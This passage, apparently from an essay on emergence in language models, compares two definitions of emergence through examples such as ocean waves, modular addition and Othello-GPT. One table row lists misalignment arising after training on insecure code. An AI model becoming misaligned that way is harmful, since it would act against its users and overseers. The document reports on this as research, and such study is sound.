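Krakauer and colleagues may not need to require evidence from inside a model. One of their own examples of a successful higher-level theory is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. People used it for thousands of years without examining neurons. If outside observation is enough to establish an effective theory of people, it's not obvious why it should never be enough for a language model. Krakauer and colleagues could answer that people learned about human behaviour in many different situations,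 while a model may have memorised the answers to a particular test. That is a good reason to demand varied evidence, including tests unlike anything in the training text, but it doesn't show that the evidence has to come from inside the model. Holtzman and colleagues' short rules for predicting a model's outputs would be a natural place to start gathering outside evidence.

### Where the two definitions disagree

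Researchers can apply both the definition by higher-level description and the definition by predictability from parts to a single model, with no smaller ones for comparison, and neither definition depends on how a test is scored. Waves in water are emergent under both. The definitions give different results when a system is hard to predict from its parts but has no simpler description, or when it has a simpler description that researchers can trace to its parts.

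| Case | By predictability from parts | By higher-level description |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean waves | Emergent | Emergent |
| The output of a hash | Emergent, unless a behaviour has to be a pattern | Not emergent |
| Modular addition in the network that researchers explained | No longer emergent | Emergent |
| Legal moves in Othello-GPT, trained on random games | Emergent at first, now partly explained | Probably emergent |
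| A large model's ability to write stories | Emergent | Unproven |
| Misalignment after training on insecure code | Emergent | Unproven, though a single internal direction may explain much of it |

The two definitions conflict most clearly over modular addition. The discovery that a few frequencies account for almost everything the network does removed the reason to call its behaviour emergent under the definition by predictability from parts, but provided one under the definition by higher-level description.

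A higher-level description doesn't always have this effect. Fluid dynamics lets engineers predict waves from bulk quantities, but predicting them from individual molecules is as hard as ever, so waves remain emergent under both definitions. The two definitions classify modular addition differently because researchers also worked out how the weights produce the frequencies. In Othello-GPT, they have done this for only some of the rules that update the board.
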